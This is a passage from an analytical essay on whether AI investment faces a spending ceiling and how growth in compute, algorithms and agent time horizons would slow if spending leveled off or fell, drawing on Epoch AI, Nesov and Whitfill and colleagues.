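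Martens then asks what would pay for $1 trillion of AI investment. If AI raises productivity by 3 percent in the nine tenths of the economy outside the digital sector, GDP rises by 2.7 percent, which is $1 trillion in an economy of $37 trillion. If AI companies collect only half of that gain, the economy has to be twice as large, about $74 trillion, to cover the investment. The advanced economies together produce about $75 trillion, so Martens considers $1 trillion a credible choking point for AI investment.

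Companies reached roughly that level of annual spending in 2026 and still plan to increase it. This doesn't refute Martens, because most of the hardware has yet to earn back its cost. But the calculation is too strict, since it sets one year's gain against hardware that works for several years. With a four-year life and a 15 percent return, $1 trillion has to earn $350 billion a year, and a productivity gain of about 1 percent would be enough. (Like Martens's calculation, this leaves out running costs.)

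Spending $1 trillion every year is harder to justify. After four years, the hardware in use would have to earn $1.4 trillion a year, and productivity outside the digital sector would have to stay about 4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. That is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not additional annual growth. Spending 5 percent of the advanced economies' output would require a rise of about 16 percent.

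Published forecasts of the gain differ widely. Martens cites one by the economist Daron Acemoglu of at most 0.5 percent over a decade, and one by Goldman Sachs of nearly 10 percent. On the assumptions above, a gain of 0.5 percent would support AI investment of about $120 billion a year. A gain of 10 percent would support $2.4 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of the advanced economies' output.

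Measured productivity hasn't yet risen enough to support the higher forecasts. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter wrote that the boom was visible in investment data but not in productivity data. Studies of particular jobs have found gains, such as an average of 14 percent among call center workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom Martens cites, found that new software can lower measured productivity at first, while companies pay to reorganize their work, and raise it later. The weak national figures may be temporary for the same reason, but the hardware bought today could wear out before productivity rises.

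### What evidence would favor each side

| Observation | Would suggest that AI can raise its ceiling | Would suggest that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue from outside the industry | Approaches $460 billion to $640 billion in 2027 and keeps pace with capex | Falls further behind capex |
| Rent for a new rack of the kind Carpinelli and colleagues studied | Stays well above $1.8 million a year as more capacity opens | Falls to about that level or below |
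| Financing | Lenders accept AI developers' own credit | Lenders keep requiring guarantees from suppliers |
| Productivity | Rises several percent above its earlier trend | Stays close to that trend after companies have reorganized around AI |
| World output growth | Passes 10 percent a year and keeps accelerating | Stays near its usual rate |

Rising capex is not on the list because it is consistent with either view. Railroad and telecom investment also rose until shortly before collapsing.

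Evidence from revenue will probably come before evidence from productivity. Hardware bought in 2026 with a four-year life has to earn back its cost by about 2030, which may be too early to measure AI's full effect on productivity. The revenue figures for autumn 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's revenue was still growing almost fast enough to match capex growth of 2.7× a year, while OpenAI's had stopped growing.

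## How fast AI compute would grow after spending levels off

Once AI spending reaches its ceiling, only better price-performance and economic growth can still increase the compute that companies buy each year. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year and output growing 2 percent, it would grow

1.49 × 1.02 = 1.52× a year

or double about every 20 months, compared with every six months at fourfold growth. A thousandfold increase would take more than 16 years instead of five.

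Compute growth would depend almost entirely on how fast price-performance improves. If it improves by 36 to 66 percent a year, the 90 percent interval, compute would double every 16 to 25 months. At the 30 percent that many analyses assume, compute would double about every two and a half years. Growth could be slower still if falling costs depend on rising production.

Counting operations leaves out improvements in how much useful work each unit of compute does. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each unit of compute ran about 1.8 times as much agent work. If that continued, capacity for agents would still grow about 2.7× a year after spending leveled off. But the estimate relies on a single year of data, and some of the gain may not be repeatable.

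### Why the slowdown would be gradual

Developers run their models on all the chips in operation, not just those bought in the past year. If the compute added each year has tripled every year, the total stock is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 times the last year's additions, so two thirds of the stock is less than a year old. The actual figures are close to this. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

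Suppose companies added the equivalent of 10 million H100s last year, bringing the total stock to 15 million. Spending had been doubling every year but now stays flat in inflation-adjusted dollars, while chips keep improving 1.49× a year. The table shows the results first without retirements, then with every chip scrapped after four years.

| Years after spending levels off | Added that year (millions of H100s) | Stock (millions of H100s) | Growth in stock | Growth in stock if chips last four years |
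|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 200% | 200% |
| 1 | 14.9 | 29.9 | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 52.1 | 74% | 72% |
| 3 | 33.1 | 85.2 | 63% | 59% |
| 4 | 49.3 | 134.5 | 58% | 49% |
| 5 | 73.4 | 207.9 | 55% | 49% |

Growth in additions drops immediately from 200 to 49 percent, but the stock still nearly doubles in the first year. Retirements make little difference at first because the oldest chips are a tiny part of the total. The assumed four-year chip life may also be too short. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that many AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after manufacture. With a six-year life, growth in the first three years is almost the same as with no retirements.

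Additions have recently grown more slowly than in the example, about 2.5× a year since 2024. If they grew at that rate until spending leveled off, the stock would grow 89, 70 and 62 percent in the first three years afterward. Growth in additions may already be slowing further, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

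### Larger projects take longer

Growth could also slow before spending reaches a ceiling. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that the lead time between planning an AI model and releasing it gets longer as the developer invests more in compute.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
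| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In the table, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. This slows growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next one. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

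Edelman and Ho start from OpenAI's compute, which is worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would fall to 1.8× a year and a $1 trillion cluster would arrive almost two years late. Edelman and Ho instead let the delays accumulate from one expansion to the next, which moves the date from about 2030 to 2035. That delay is probably too long, since they also say that lead times might rise by only four months for each tenfold increase. In that case, growth would slow only to 2.0× a year if the delays didn't accumulate.

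The largest projects show no clear sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Companies can also shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money, or by relying on sales forecasts instead of actual revenue.

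Chip factories are harder to build quickly. Wiblin reports that the number of machines for printing advanced chips is growing only 20 percent a year. AI chip production has grown much faster, partly because manufacturers have shifted capacity from chips for phones, computers and games. Once there is no more capacity to shift, supplying more AI chips will depend on new factories, which have the longest lead times in the table.

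Compute growth would also slow only after a delay, because data centers take a long time to build. If investors stopped raising their commitments in 2028, data centers they had approved in 2026 and 2027 would still be opening.

### Nesov's projection

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates when such a slowdown would happen. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Total computing speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year.

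The cost of such a training system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35× a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and thinks the 2030 figure probably can't happen unless AI passes important capability thresholds first.

If funding stops rising after 2028, compute growth slows to the rate at which price-performance improves, which Nesov puts at 1.4× a year. Compute for the largest training runs would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. With the newer estimate of 1.49× a year and spending that grows with the economy, the second increase would take 18 years instead of 22. Both estimates are uncertain because they assume that chips keep improving at a steady rate for about two decades.

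A commenter on the post reached a similar rate from the supply of chips. The commenter expected that, after a slowdown, chip production would grow 1.3× a year and chip performance 1.2×, so compute would grow 1.56× a year. The commenter also thought Nvidia would lose most of its profit margin once demand stopped rising so fast. According to a calculation in a reply, removing even 60 percent of a system's total cost would shorten Nesov's 22 years by less than three.

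The buildout has kept up with Nesov's projection so far. The planned Abilene site was equivalent to 1.0 million to 1.25 million H100s, and the largest known data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. If the size of the largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 15 million, the size of Nesov's 2028 system, in late 2028. But Meta's Hyperion, the largest future site that Epoch AI names, should have only 3.7 million in January 2028, when the largest site would need about 6 million to stay on that trend. Other companies may announce something larger, and developers can train one model across several sites.

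Newer projections mostly put the slowdown between 2028 and the early 2030s. OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast implies that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Wiblin expects training compute to slow around 2030, when AI will be using a very large share of all chips and memory. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) argues that exponential growth will probably continue through 2030, though a change in investors' mood, strict regulation or shortages of chips and energy could end it sooner. None of these projections contradicts Nesov's by more than a few years.

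According to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, the stock of compute would grow for years even if capital expenditure stayed flat, and developers could still do research and train new models on the chips they had. The newsletter therefore rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029.

### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, gives the most direct estimate. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

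In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. As algorithms get better, further improvements become harder to find. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then in the long run

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

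Here *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1 percent of additional training compute, about 0.45, and *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1 percent of additional experiment compute, about 0.95. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In the model, horizons would therefore double about every 20 months if spending stayed a constant share of output. Going from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a working month requires a little over four doublings, which would take about seven years, compared with two and a half at the past rate.

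Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast to calculate how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. AI agents would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than if the trend continued. The delay is longer for the 80 percent rate because more of the progress toward it comes after compute growth slows.

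To test the model, the researchers compared small and large versions within the openly available Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Developers had trained the models in each family with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single value of *γ* explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizons, though gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. When the researchers accounted for this leveling off, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. The results from these two families offer modest support for the model, and they test only the effect of training compute, not whether better algorithms depend on experiments.

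Recent progress fits the model less well. Wiblin reports that time horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024, and that the best models are now too capable for METR's tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute appears to have grown about fivefold a year throughout, though data on closed models are limited. New training methods therefore seem to have sped up progress without faster growth in compute. Another such advance could offset a slowdown, but no one can plan when it will happen.

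### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects AI progress to depend more on better algorithms if compute growth slows. Better algorithms could make up for less of the slowdown if developing them also requires growing compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found evidence that much algorithmic progress depends on using more compute. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

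Most of the remaining gain seems to come from methods whose advantage increases with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and the transformers that replaced them at a range of sizes. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If these results are extrapolated to the compute of 2023, switching to the early transformer design accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data multiplies that by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold.

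Today's transformers would appear to improve 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM just because developers train them with more compute, but they wouldn't improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer. If the same relationship held while compute grew 1.52× a year instead of about fourfold, the apparent improvement relative to an LSTM would fall to about 16 percent a year.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The study also ends before reasoning models appeared. By one estimate, these improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though they cost more to run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same possibility, that algorithms improve faster at larger scales, but had too little data to test it.

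Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5× a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, compute adjusted for better algorithms grows 14-fold. If compute growth slowed to 1.52× a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the adjusted total would still grow about 5.3-fold a year, with 37 percent fewer doublings. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, there would be 70 percent fewer doublings. The 3.5× estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 2× to 37×.

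Algorithmic progress wouldn't slow immediately. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the rate of algorithmic progress would take 16 months to halve if growth in compute for experiments fell from 4× to 1.52×, assuming that doubling the experiments doubles the progress. Halving would take longer if extra experiments partly duplicated one another. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that the slowdown would take two or three years even if developers stopped adding compute and staff.

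AI could change this relationship by doing the research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers' labor, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems rapidly improving their own algorithms on a fixed number of chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent, instead of 50. But AI systems doing research could increase in number far faster than human researchers.

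The main open question about automated research is therefore whether compute will be the bottleneck. One of the best pieces of evidence against an acceleration, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that more researchers, human or AI, may need more compute for their experiments. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress, or might raise it 10- or 20-fold. If the larger figures are right, flat spending would hardly slow AI progress, at least for a while.

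Data could limit progress even if compute kept growing. Nesov estimates that a 2028 model that uses only a small part of its network for each word would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Developers might reach that total by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but repeated text would probably work less well than new text. A second 2,000-fold increase in compute would then improve models less than the first.

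### If spending falls instead

Spending could also fall rather than level off. Annual additions of American railroad track fell 72 percent in the four years after 1871. The table shows how AI compute would grow if spending fell 70 percent in a single year and stayed at that level, while chips kept improving 1.49× a year. It starts from the same stock as before.

| Years after the change | Growth in stock: flat spending, no retirements | Growth in stock: spending down 70%, no retirements | Growth in stock: spending down 70%, chips last four years |
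|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 74% | 34% | 29% |
| 3 | 63% | 38% | 27% |
| 4 | 58% | 41% | 15% |
| 5 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Stock after five years, compared with the start | 14 times | 4.9 times | 3.6 times |

Even after such a collapse, the stock would keep growing. If chips last four years, growth would be slowest in the fourth year, when owners retire the large batch they bought just before spending fell. The stock would shrink that year only if spending had fallen by about 80 percent or more.

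An individual developer's compute could do much worse than the industry total. A company that lost its investors might have to stop its experiments and give up its rented chips within months, while someone else kept using those chips. Rents would probably fall, so developers that still had money could get more compute than before.

A fall in spending could also be followed by a new boom. If spending returned to its old level over the next four years, it would grow 1.35× a year, and because chips would also improve, the compute companies bought would double every year. Like the later railroad booms, this growth would be partly a recovery and wouldn't show that the ceiling on spending had risen.
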